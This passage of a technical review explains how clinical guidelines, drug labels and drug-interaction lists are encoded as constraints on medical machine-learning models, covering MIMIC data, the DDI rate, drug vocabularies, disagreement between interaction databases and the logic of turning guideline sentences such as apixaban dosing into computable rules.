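# Encoding clinical guidelines and drug-interaction rules as constraints on medical machine-learning models

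## Clinical predictors, clinical rules and what it means to constrain a model

A clinical predictor is a computer program that takes a patient's data and returns an estimate or a suggested treatment. Most current predictors use machine learning, which means developers fit the program to the records of earlier patients and it applies the patterns it finds to new patients. Clinical rules come instead from guidelines written by professional bodies, drug labels agreed between manufacturers and regulators, and pharmacology databases that list drugs that interact. Constraining a model with these rules means writing them in a form that a computer can evaluate, then using them to limit the model's output even where past records suggest a different output.

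The main argument for constraining a model with clinical rules, made by Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024) in *Medical-informed machine learning*, is that even a rare error is ethically hard to accept if a known rule would have prevented it. They apply this even to models that beat the guideline on average. They add that liability might keep such a model out of practice if it fails on cases the existing protocol handles well. The argument applies in full to clear rules without exceptions, but many clinical rules have plenty of exceptions, and enforcing such rules can itself cause errors.

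### Risk scores, recommenders and policies

The simplest predictor is a risk score, which turns a patient's data into a probability. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for reporting studies of such models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic ones, which estimate whether something will happen later. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (2026) is a prognostic example that predicts death in an intensive care unit (ICU). A risk score doesn't prescribe treatment, so rules about drug combinations don't apply to it, but other medical knowledge can constrain it. For instance, a developer can require that the estimated risk of diabetes never falls as blood glucose rises.

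A medication recommender scores many drugs for one patient and outputs a set of them. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) describes one called EviDrug. Its inputs are the diagnosis and procedure codes from the patient's current and earlier hospital stays, and the drugs the patient received during the earlier stays. In the paper's largest experiment, EviDrug computes a probability for each of 201 drug classes and recommends every class with a probability of at least 0.3. The training target is the set of drugs that clinicians prescribed.

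Jaccard similarity, the usual accuracy measure for recommenders, also compares the recommended drugs with the recorded ones. It is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in either. EviDrug scores about 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, the best result of the thirteen methods compared. The measure gives a model the same credit for reproducing a bad prescription as for reproducing a good one.

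A policy picks treatment step by step as the patient's condition changes. Developers usually build one with reinforcement learning, which describes care as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure had collapsed because of an infection and who were already receiving norepinephrine. Both drugs raise blood pressure.

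In their setup, time runs in one-hour steps for up to 120 hours. The state at each step combines fixed facts such as age with 14 changing measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results and organ support. The action is whether or not to start vasopressin. The reward is a weighted mix of survival to discharge, blood pressure, an organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe shock. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward one hour later count for 99% as much. The resulting policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals' data, where clinicians had started it in 31%. So a policy can differ greatly from the care it was trained on. This is less likely with a recommender fitted to past prescriptions, because it is trained to match them.

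### What the models learn from

All of these models learn from electronic health records, and a large share of the research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an ICU between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 ICU stays. It holds laboratory results, clinicians' orders, prescriptions, a log of the drugs nurses gave, bedside measurements, and diagnosis codes from hospital billing. Researchers get access after completing a course on protecting research participants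 and signing a data use agreement.

Some features of MIMIC-IV limit how well clinical rules can be applied to it. To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount and gave only a window of about three years for when the care took place. A developer therefore can't check a prescription against the guideline that was in force that month. Diagnoses come from billing codes, so a rule that looks for a kidney disease code will miss patients whose disease was never coded. The curators also left the data uncleaned on purpose and warn that it reflects the "idiosyncrasies of that practice".

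Some of those idiosyncrasies are risky prescriptions. *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared the drug sets in MIMIC-III with a list of interacting pairs and found that about 8.1% of the pairs doctors had prescribed together were on the list. The rate was slightly higher for two models that used no interaction data: 8.3% for a logistic regression and 8.4% for a neural network called RETAIN. Yang and colleagues conclude that doctors sometimes prescribe interacting drugs by mistake, and that a model trained on their prescriptions can recommend more interacting drugs as it gets better at its task. Some of the 8.1% may be deliberate, though, since doctors also combine listed drugs knowingly and watch for problems.

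A model that imitates clinicians can learn the wrong treatment pattern even when the clinicians were right. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained a model on MIMIC-III to reproduce the doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs that clinicians gave to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then set every test patient's lactate to the same value, changed nothing else, and repeated this for 15 values from low to very high. Guidelines call for resuscitation guided by lactate, so treatment should intensify as lactate rises. Instead, the model's treatment intensity fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate and only partly recovered at the extreme.

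Ren and Liao suggest that end-of-life care explains this pattern. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, clinicians withdraw blood-pressure drugs, and such patients often have high lactate. The training data had no label for the change of goal, so the withdrawal looks like a response to the lactate. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly without the label. A comparison model, which had no access to earlier doses and differed in several other ways, raised treatment by about 10% over the same range. Its error in predicting clinicians' doses was more than seven times larger, so anyone choosing between the two on imitation accuracy would have picked the model that reduces treatment as the patient gets sicker.

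Training a model to maximize a reward rather than to imitate doctors doesn't remove the problem, because the treatment outcomes it learns from also come from the records. *Medical world models* (2026) lists the sources of distortion as physician behavior, institutional practice and selection of who gets which treatment. If doctors reserve a strong drug for their sickest patients, the records will contain many deaths among the patients who received it.

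### Recommendations, contraindications and interactions

A guideline recommendation is advice on what to do for a described group of patients, and its wording signals how firm the advice is. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues' summary, international sepsis guidelines recommend norepinephrine as the first drug for raising blood pressure, but only suggest considering vasopressin when blood pressure still responds poorly.

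A contraindication is a condition of the patient that rules out a drug. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, uses two typical contraindications, advanced kidney disease for anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and active liver disease for cholesterol-lowering statins. It scores contraindications separately from conflicts between drugs.

A drug-drug interaction (DDI) is a change in the effect or toxicity of one drug caused by taking another. Aro, Wojszel and colleagues (2026), in *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy*, describe two mechanisms. In the first, the drugs' effects add up or oppose each other, as when a blood thinner and an anti-inflammatory painkiller together raise the risk of bleeding. In the second, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes the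 other, so the usual dose becomes too much or too little.

A contraindication involves one drug and one patient, so a program can check for contraindications one drug at a time. Interactions have to be checked in pairs, because a drug that is acceptable alone can cause problems when combined with another. A list of separate drug scores cannot represent this.

Rules also differ in whether they allow exceptions. A program can enforce a prohibition such as "Never combine A and B" using only the drug list. Much interaction advice is instead a recommendation, such as "Avoid combining A and B unless the benefit outweighs the risk", and applying it requires information about the benefit, the risk, and perhaps whether anyone plans to monitor the patient. Aro and colleagues point out that the importance of an interaction depends on the patient's other diseases, competing reasons for treatment, physical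 reserve and goals, and that screening tools can't determine whether a drug is appropriate without that context. Encoding a recommendation as a prohibition will block some correct treatment, while encoding a prohibition as a recommendation lets dangerous combinations through.

### The DDI rate and a running example

Researchers usually measure how well a recommender respects an interaction list with the DDI rate. For a recommended set $Y$ of $n$ drugs,

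$$
\text{DDI rate}(Y) = \frac{\text{flagged pairs in } Y}{\text{all pairs in } Y} = \frac{\text{flagged pairs in } Y}{n(n-1)/2}.
$$

The number of drug pairs grows quickly with the size of the set. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the recommended sets contain about 27 drugs on average. Twenty-seven drugs form 351 pairs, so a DDI rate of 0.08 still means about 28 flagged pairs for one patient. The violation rate, the share of outputs that break at least one encoded rule, can be very different from the DDI rate on the same data. Under a ban on all flagged pairs, every one of those sets would count as a violation.

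Papers also average the rate differently. *MedConsultBench* computes a rate for each case and takes the mean, counting only drug pairs graded as major or contraindicated in its database. Li and colleagues pool the pairs from all patients, which gives more weight to patients on many drugs. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable unless the list and the averaging match. A low rate also may not mean safer care, and Agarwal and colleagues state that "safety" in their paper refers only to the benchmark's interaction limit.

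A small invented case makes the different kinds of constraint easier to compare. A model must pick exactly three drugs for a patient and has produced these scores:

| Drug | Common use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone | irregular heartbeat | 0.90 |
| Warfarin | preventing blood clots | 0.80 |
| Simvastatin | high cholesterol | 0.75 |
| Digoxin | heart failure, irregular heartbeat | 0.70 |
| Omeprazole | excess stomach acid | 0.40 |
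| Vitamin D | deficiency | 0.35 |

The interaction list flags amiodarone with each of warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin. Without any constraint, the model selects the three highest-scoring drugs: amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin. The list flags two of their three pairs, so the DDI rate is 2/3.

The list is deliberately simplified. Real lists often grade pairs by severity, and some would flag more pairs among these six drugs. Clinicians do prescribe amiodarone with warfarin, typically with a lower warfarin dose and more frequent blood tests, but a yes-or-no list can't represent that option.

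### Where a constraint acts

A developer can apply a rule at several points between the records and the patient:

```
past records → training → scores → choosing the set → finished output → clinician
                   ↑                      ↑                  ↑
            soft constraint        hard constraint      rule check
```

Rules can enter even earlier. Sirocchi and colleagues also map medical knowledge onto data preparation and the choice of input variables. The diagram shows only the points where a rule directly affects the output.

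A soft constraint is a penalty, usually applied during training, that makes violations less likely without ruling them out. Yang and colleagues, for example, add a term to the training objective that grows when both drugs of a flagged pair get high scores, so training has to balance agreement with past prescriptions against avoiding interactions. In the running example, a soft constraint would have changed the six scores before anyone saw them. The effect can be modest. EviDrug's DDI rate on MIMIC-IV was 0.0522 with its penalty, against 0.0574 for the same model after equally long training without it. Li and colleagues also point out that the penalty can shrink without changing the recommended set, because scores can move without any drug crossing the threshold for selection.

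A hard constraint is a limit that no output may break. In a recommender, the program applies it when choosing the set. Agarwal and colleagues leave the model's scores unchanged and search among sets of a fixed size that stay within a budget of flagged pairs for the one with the highest total score. Even a loose limit is hard if it is always enforced, so a budget of 28 flagged pairs is a hard constraint if the program never exceeds it. In the running example, amiodarone would keep its score of 0.90, but some combinations that contain it might be ruled out.

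A rule check is a separate program that tests a finished output and then passes, repairs, blocks or escalates it. It suits systems that developers can't easily modify internally, such as large language models. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026), a language model proposes at most 30 drugs. A rule module then removes the lower-scoring drug from each pair that breaks an interaction rule, along with any drug that fails its contraindication test, until the remaining set meets both limits. If a model recommended amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin together, a check like this would act only after the model had finished its answer.

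Besides repair, a check can escalate a case, which means handing it to a clinician. Escalation is often more sensible when a rule allows exceptions, because the clinician may know a reason for an exception that isn't in the record. The clinician can then change the prescription or override the alert and go ahead with the original one.

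## Drug-interaction lists and the vocabularies that connect them to patient records

A rule such as "avoid combining diltiazem with lovastatin" names two drugs, but a hospital record identifies what the patient received by codes for particular products. To check whether the rule applies, a program has to match those codes to the drugs in the rule. It does this using medical vocabularies, which are standard sets of codes for drugs, diseases or findings. A vocabulary that also states how its concepts relate to one another is called an ontology.

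Four vocabularies are common in this work. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, names drugs at several levels of detail, from a particular tablet to its active ingredient, and records how the levels connect. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, from the World Health Organization (WHO), groups drugs by the organ system they act on, their use and their chemistry. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), also from WHO, sorts diagnoses into categories for statistics and billing. SNOMED CT describes diseases, findings and procedures in finer detail and links each concept to broader and narrower ones.

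Interaction rules need only the drug vocabularies, but contraindication rules also need the disease vocabularies. To forbid ibuprofen in advanced kidney disease, a developer working with ICD has to list every relevant code, such as N18.4 for stage 4 disease. With SNOMED CT, the developer can name one broad concept and have the program include every concept beneath it. MIMIC-IV stores diagnoses as ICD codes, so a rule written in SNOMED CT needs a mapping table before it can run there. Hospitals usually finalize billing codes after discharge, so a live check can't rely on them for the current stay.

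### From a package code to an edge

Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, give a worked example with diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, and lovastatin, a statin. They start from the RxNorm entry for each product. A US prescription record often starts one step earlier, with a National Drug Code that identifies the maker, the product and the package. The full path for the diltiazem prescription looks like this:

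| Stage | What the program has | What it has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Package code | one maker's package of capsules | nothing yet |
| RxNorm clinical drug | 830795, a 24-hour diltiazem hydrochloride 360 mg extended-release oral capsule | maker, package size |
| RxNorm precise ingredient | diltiazem hydrochloride | strength, form, route |
| RxNorm ingredient | diltiazem | the salt |
| ATC level 4 | C08DB, benzothiazepine derivatives | which drug in the class |

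The program maps the lovastatin tablet in the same way, from clinical drug 197904 to the ingredient lovastatin to the statin class, C10AA. It then looks for the pair in the interaction graph, a network in which drugs are points and each flagged pair is an edge. The edge joins diltiazem and lovastatin if the graph uses ingredients, or C08DB and C10AA if it uses classes.

Some of the dropped details matter, such as whether a product is topical. Peters and colleagues removed creams and other topical products before matching, because ingredient-level interactions usually concern drugs that circulate through the body. Without that step, a program would treat a skin gel like a tablet with the same ingredient.

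Failed matches are harder to notice. One of the two lists in the study, NDF-RT from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, held 10,831 interactions. Thirty-eight of its drugs had no usable match in RxNorm, and discarding them removed 1,379 interactions. This loss matters little in a research comparison, but in a working rule check, each of those interactions would be a rule that never applies, and nobody would see an error message.

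### When a class stands for all its drugs

ATC codes have five levels, and each level adds characters to the one above. Simvastatin's code is C10AA01. The letter C stands for the cardiovascular system, C10 for drugs that modify blood lipids, C10A for those not combined with another type of drug, C10AA for statins, and the last two digits for simvastatin. Some drugs have several codes. Aspirin has one as a blood thinner and another as a painkiller, so its ingredient name alone doesn't determine its class.

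Many medication recommenders predict a drug class instead of a specific drug, which gives the model fewer labels to learn and more past prescriptions for each. However, every drug in a class then shares the same edges, even when only some of the drugs have a given interaction. For example, an expert panel's list of high-priority interactions for the US government, described further below, includes a group labeled with the class name for statins. As Peters and colleagues expand the list, that group contains only simvastatin and lovastatin, which interact with amiodarone, among other drugs.

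Suppose a developer draws an edge between two classes whenever any of their members interact. At level 4, this links amiodarone's class to all statins, including pravastatin, which the list doesn't name. At level 3, the edge also links flecainide to ezetimibe, because flecainide shares amiodarone's broader group and ezetimibe shares simvastatin's. Requiring every pair of members to interact would remove the edge between amiodarone and simvastatin, so no edge between classes can represent both simvastatin and pravastatin correctly.

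Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRx-Agent* that the broad categories in existing benchmarks ignore safety differences between subgroups and can lead to overestimates of risk. Their system predicts level-4 codes, which solve the flecainide problem but not the pravastatin one. They report better accuracy on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV while controlling interactions and contraindications.

The same coarseness affects how researchers grade errors. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) scores an error by how far apart the recommended and recorded drugs are in the ATC hierarchy, from 0 for the same level-4 code to 1 for different main groups. "Severity" here means distance from the recorded drug, not danger to the patient. Recommending simvastatin to a patient who had received pravastatin would score 0, even if the patient was also taking amiodarone,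 which interacts with simvastatin.

Interaction lists mostly state their pairs by active ingredient, so modeling drugs at that level avoids having to guess which members of a drug class a warning covers. It also handles combination tablets, because the program can split a tablet into its two ingredients and check each. The drawbacks are that the model needs more labels, with fewer training examples for rare drugs, and that ingredient names don't specify dose or route.

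The choice of level also changes the DDI rate. Under the same government list, a patient taking amiodarone and pravastatin has a DDI rate of 1 with class edges and 0 with ingredient edges. So a model that has a lower rate than another model at one level may not have a lower rate at the other.

### Curated lists, labels and the government's short list

Hospitals mostly buy their interaction lists from companies such as First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum and Lexicomp, whose editors read the literature, decide which drug pairs to include and grade them. Merative's *MDX Drug Interactions Policy*, which governs Micromedex, excludes effects that aren't clinically relevant and classifies the remaining interactions by severity, speed of onset and documentation. Lexicomp attaches an action to its grades. Category D means "consider changing the treatment" and X means "generally avoid the combination",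 according to *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*.

Liability concerns give commercial publishers a reason to list too many interactions. Malone (2023) blames these concerns for the failure of most commercial databases and record systems to provide meaningful interaction support. According to Malone, off-the-shelf systems generally raise an alert whenever both drugs of a listed pair are present, and the alert is inappropriate more often than not.

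Expert-curated lists may also include pairs that no one has studied in patients. The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British drug reference, marks some of its interactions as "theoretical". Editors may have inferred these from laboratory work or from how other drugs in the class behave. A developer who avoids class edges can therefore still import inferences based on drug class through the list.

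DrugBank is free for many research uses, which makes it attractive to model builders. Each entry names two ingredients and describes the effect in a sentence or two, sometimes with the likely molecular mechanism. Its makers did not design it mainly for clinical use, and the 2014 version that Peters and colleagues examined listed 12,128 interactions without severity grades. A processed copy of a later version, used in *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models*, covers 192,284 drug pairs. Two papers that report using DrugBank may therefore be enforcing very different rules.

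Much of the content of drug-interaction lists comes from drug labels. For example, DrugBank's entry for omeprazole and clopidogrel repeats the advice in clopidogrel's prescribing information to avoid the combination. But each label is prose about one drug, and some labels warn against a whole category, such as drugs that block a certain liver enzyme. Someone then has to decide which drugs belong in that category. Merative keeps its own enzyme lists for this.

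The government's list is much shorter. An expert panel drew it up for the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees US standards for electronic records. The panel considered how existing databases graded each interaction, what harm it causes, what makes a patient more vulnerable and whether alternatives exist. When expanded into individual drugs, the list has 360 pairs among 86 drugs. ONC also has a companion list of interactions. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* describes these as not requiring an interruptive alert in any care environment.

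### TWOSIDES and what its associations mean

TWOSIDES has a different origin from all of these. Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues mined it from reports that clinicians, patients and companies send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they suspect a drug has caused harm. For each pair of drugs and each side effect, the calculation asks whether reports that name both drugs mention the side effect unusually often. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

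$$
\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}
$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that list both drugs and the side effect, and $b$ is the number that list both drugs but not the side effect. $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding counts for comparison reports from patients who did not take the pair. If 50 of 1,000 reports on a pair mention bleeding, and 100 of 10,000 comparison reports do, the PRR is 0.05/0.01 = 5.

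A ratio of 5 does not mean the pair makes bleeding five times as likely, because the calculation uses only reports of suspected harm and leaves out the many patients who took both drugs without trouble. The patients on the pair may also differ from the others. Tatonetti's *Biomedical discovery through data mining and data science* gives two examples. Drugs that doctors often prescribed alongside the painkiller Vioxx show a link with heart attacks, and diabetes drugs show a link with high blood sugar, which is a sign of the disease itself.

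Tatonetti's team tried to remove such false links with a method called SCRUB, which compares reports that otherwise list similar drugs and illnesses. It assumes that these drugs and illnesses describe the patient well enough, so a false link can survive when they don't, for example because nobody recorded how frail the patient was. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions*, which trains models on TWOSIDES, warns against reading the dataset's associations as causal, since most may not have been validated in clinical studies.

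Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases* lists 868,221 associations that the researchers could not clearly attribute to either drug alone, and another 3,782,910 for which the pair has a higher score than each drug separately. The total, 4,651,131, is exactly the number of known associations that Jimenez and Paccanaro (2026), in *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings*, count in the version they use to train models. About 81% of that version therefore comes from the second, less specific group.

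Jimenez and Paccanaro counted 63,473 drug pairs with at least one associated side effect, out of 207,690 possible pairs among 645 drugs. A developer who prohibited all of these pairs would ban 31% of possible combinations. These pairs average about 73 side effects each, partly because many terms overlap, such as "high blood pressure" and "increased blood pressure". To get a usable list, the developer has to choose which side effects matter and how strong the signal must be. For example, *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* accepts only pairs with a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 5 as positive examples of liver injury.

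A missing association doesn't prove safety either. Jimenez and Paccanaro compared the version of TWOSIDES that covers reports up to 2009 with one that runs to 2014, and found 3,642,690 associations that the older version lacked. Some recommenders still treat missing information as evidence that drugs don't interact. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) converts TWOSIDES into a table with a 1 for each drug pair with a documented interaction and a 0 for every other pair. Drugs that TWOSIDES doesn't cover get only zeros, so the model receives no interaction penalty for recommending them.

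### How far the lists differ

The curated lists largely don't match, so a developer's choice of list matters. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, translated the First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum knowledge bases into RxNorm and compared them. Together the three contained 8.6 million pairs of clinical drugs, of which 79% were in only one database and 5% were in all three. Because these are pairs of products, two ingredients that each come in ten strengths and forms can produce a hundred pairs, so drugs sold in many forms weigh heavily in these percentages.

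Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) found much the same when they counted ingredients. Their paper, *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, compared the BNF, Micromedex and the Thesaurus, the French medicines agency's official list. They found that 78% of interactions appeared in only one list. That share fell to 56% when they kept only drugs that appear in all three, so differences in drug coverage explain part of the disagreement, but well under half of it.

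| Comparison | Lists | Interactions in total | In one list only | In all lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million product pairs | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, shared drugs only | the same three | 44,719 | 56% | 16% |
| Peters and colleagues | NDF-RT, DrugBank | 18,143 | 85% | 15% |

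Later comparisons of single drug classes also found little agreement between sources. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* examined three databases used in Switzerland and found that 13% of the interactions were listed in all three. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six common antidepressants in five tools. Depending on the antidepressant, all five tools agreed on only 12% to 20% of the drugs that at least one of them flagged.

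The differences are much smaller for the most dangerous combinations, at least among commercial products. Fung and colleagues found that each of their three databases covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that the ONC list would generate. Peters and colleagues found only 211 of the 360 ONC pairs in DrugBank and 207 in NDF-RT, which are both free, and 88 pairs were in neither. Multum, which they checked through a public website, had 91%. That is lower than Fung and colleagues' figure, but Peters and colleagues counted each pair once, while Fung and colleagues counted alerts on real prescriptions, where rare pairs have little effect on the percentage.

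Evidence on severity grades is more mixed. Fung and colleagues generally found more agreement than disagreement, especially on which pairs are contraindicated, and concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. Agreement looks worse for particular drugs. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 61% of the interactions as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. For the antibiotic clarithromycin with the antidepressant fluvoxamine, Xu and colleagues found that three tools rated the interaction severe, one moderate and one minor.

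The same team then checked actual prescriptions from a Beijing hospital against two databases. In *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), they compared severity grades for 32 drug pairs that both Micromedex and Lexi-Interact, Lexicomp's interaction tool, had flagged. The grades matched for five pairs, and Micromedex gave the higher grade for the other 27. A developer therefore can't assume that a word like "major" means the same thing in different lists. The result doesn't refute Fung and colleagues, who compared different products across all drugs.

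### What the choice of list forbids

The choice of interaction list determines which drug combinations a constrained model must avoid. In the Beijing prescriptions, Lexi-Interact flagged 1,335 interactions and Micromedex flagged 939. But if a hospital banned every interaction graded major or worse, the ban would catch 932 interactions using Micromedex and only 130 using Lexi-Interact.

The size of a list is also a poor guide to how restrictive it will be in practice. In Fung and colleagues' comparison, Multum had slightly more drug pairs than Micromedex (4.8 million against 4.5 million) but would have produced fewer alerts per 1,000 prescriptions (84 against 145). First DataBank would have produced 25. The number of alerts depends on how often doctors prescribe the listed drugs together. Fewer alerts may mean missed dangers, but too many can lead clinicians to dismiss the important ones.

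Even the six-drug example from the previous section shows this effect. Its list flags amiodarone with each of warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin. If flagged pairs are banned, the highest-scoring set of three drugs is warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin, with a total score of 2.25. The ONC list flags only amiodarone with simvastatin, so the best permitted set becomes amiodarone, warfarin and digoxin, with a total of 2.40. Changing only the list therefore changes whether the patient gets amiodarone.

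Neither list is obviously safer. The longer one rules out a drug the patient may need, while the shorter one permits the combination but can't require the lower doses of warfarin and digoxin that usually go with it. This suggests using different lists for different kinds of constraint. A short list of pairs that almost nobody should take together is a reasonable basis for a hard limit. A long commercial list is better suited to a penalty or a check that refers the case to a clinician, because many of its entries advise monitoring or a dose change. A developer who starts from a free list should at least test whether it contains the high-priority pairs, since DrugBank lacked about 40% of them in 2014.

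## Turning guideline text into rules a computer can run

An entry in an interaction list is nearly a rule already because it names two drugs and flags the pair. Sentences in guidelines and drug labels take more work. Their writers use words like "adult" and "severe" without defining them, leave out exceptions that every doctor knows, and assume a reader who can examine the patient. To turn such a sentence into a rule a computer can run, a developer has to separate its condition, action and exceptions, match every term to a field in the patient's record, and decide what the program does when a field is empty.

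### From a sentence to a rule

Apixaban is a blood thinner that many patients take to prevent strokes from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug, the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day in "nonvalvular" atrial fibrillation, which means that the patient has no serious heart-valve disease. The dose falls to 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age of 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. As a rule:

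```
FOR   apixaban in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation
IF    at least two of: age >= 80, weight <= 60 kg, creatinine >= 1.5 mg/dL
THEN  2.5 mg twice daily
ELSE  5 mg twice daily
```

The rule is wrong without its first line, which is easy to leave out. After a hip or knee replacement, the labeled dose is 2.5 mg whatever the patient's age or weight, and for the first week of treating a clot in the leg or lung it is 10 mg. A program that applied the two-of-three test to these patients would flag correct prescriptions.

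Elsewhere, the label lists exceptions for drugs that raise apixaban levels, including the antifungal ketoconazole and the HIV drug ritonavir. FDA advises halving a 5 or 10 mg dose when an adult also takes one of these drugs, and avoiding the combination if the patient is already on 2.5 mg. A program therefore has to determine the patient's apixaban dose before it applies the interaction rule.

Next, the developer ties each term to a field in the record. Age follows from the date of birth. Weight and creatinine are harder, because a record may hold dozens of measurements and the dosing section doesn't specify which one to use. Even the latest creatinine may be two years old, or come from a day when the patient was badly dehydrated. Many laboratories outside the US also report creatinine in micromoles per liter, where the threshold of 1.5 becomes about 133. A program that compared those values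 with 1.5 without converting them would wrongly flag nearly every patient with normal kidneys.

Many records list diagnoses and drugs without linking them, so the indication (the reason for the prescription) may be missing. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, inferred the indication from each drug's recommended uses and the prescribed dose. This works for aspirin, which has different uses at different doses, but it would be circular for apixaban, because the dose is what the rule checks.

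Ordinary words can need as much interpretation as numbers. *A Model-Driven Approach to Clinical Practice Guidelines Representation and Evaluation Using Standards* (Farkash, Timm and Waks, 2013) encodes the advice that adults with high blood pressure should receive drug treatment. It defines "adult" as 18 or older and "hypertensive" as having at least one reading with a systolic pressure above 140 and a diastolic pressure above 90. This definition excludes a patient whose readings are all around 170/85 but includes one who had a single reading above both thresholds years ago. The rule was meant only as a demonstration, but the system displays it to doctors in near-English, and a doctor who approved "if the patient is an adult and hypertensive" would not see either problem without opening the definitions.

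### When a value is missing

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation is 82, has a creatinine of 1.3 and has no recorded weight. Write $A$, $W$ and $C$ for the age, weight and creatinine criteria. "At least two of three" then means that at least one pair of criteria holds:

$$
(A \land W) \lor (A \land C) \lor (W \land C)
$$

Here $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The age criterion is true and the creatinine criterion is false. Ordinary true/false logic also requires a value for the weight criterion, and programs commonly treat a missing fact as false. All three pairs are then false, so the program recommends 5 mg, which is twice the labeled dose if the patient weighs 55 kg. If the program instead treats the missing weight as true, it recommends 2.5 mg. For a patient who weighs 75 kg, that is half the labeled dose and may protect less well against a stroke.

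A third truth value, "unknown", avoids the guess. An "and" is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and otherwise unknown. An "or" is true if any part is true, false if every part is false, and otherwise unknown. For this patient:

$$
(\text{true} \land \text{unknown}) \lor (\text{true} \land \text{false}) \lor (\text{unknown} \land \text{false}) = \text{unknown} \lor \text{false} \lor \text{false} = \text{unknown}
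$$

The right response is to weigh the patient. The rule needs a weight only when it could change the answer. With a creatinine of 1.6, the answer would be true at any weight, and for a 70-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3, it would be false at any weight.

Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a standard from the health-data standards organization HL7, has the third value built in under the name "null". An author can still lose it by phrasing the rule badly. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* specifies that ordinary addition returns null if any input is null, while aggregate functions such as Sum generally skip nulls. Suppose the author scores each criterion as 1, 0 or null and checks whether the total is at least 2. The results for three patients without a recorded weight are:

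| How the author writes "at least two" | Age 82, creatinine 1.3 | Age 82, creatinine 1.6 | Age 70, creatinine 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs joined by "or" | unknown | true | false |
| Scores added with + | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Scores added with Sum | false | true | false |

Only the first version is right for all three cases. The second prompts for a weight even though it can't change the answer, and the third gives the 82-year-old the full dose without a warning. The versions all agree on complete records, so tests on those wouldn't reveal the difference.

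The program also has to handle an unknown result sensibly. If the next step is "reduce the dose if true, otherwise give 5 mg", the program treats unknown as false and gives 5 mg. An unknown result can also affect other rules. If the 82-year-old takes ritonavir, the choice between half the usual dose and no apixaban depends on the missing weight. Some systems distinguish more cases. VerClin, which ties a language model to guideline rules, uses four truth values.

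### One recommendation, many rules

Lamy and colleagues built a program that flags prescriptions that depart from a guideline and explains why. They worked from five French guidelines, covering high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, blood lipids, atrial fibrillation and quitting smoking. They wrote 130 recommendations by hand in a structured form, and an algorithm expanded these into 403 rules.

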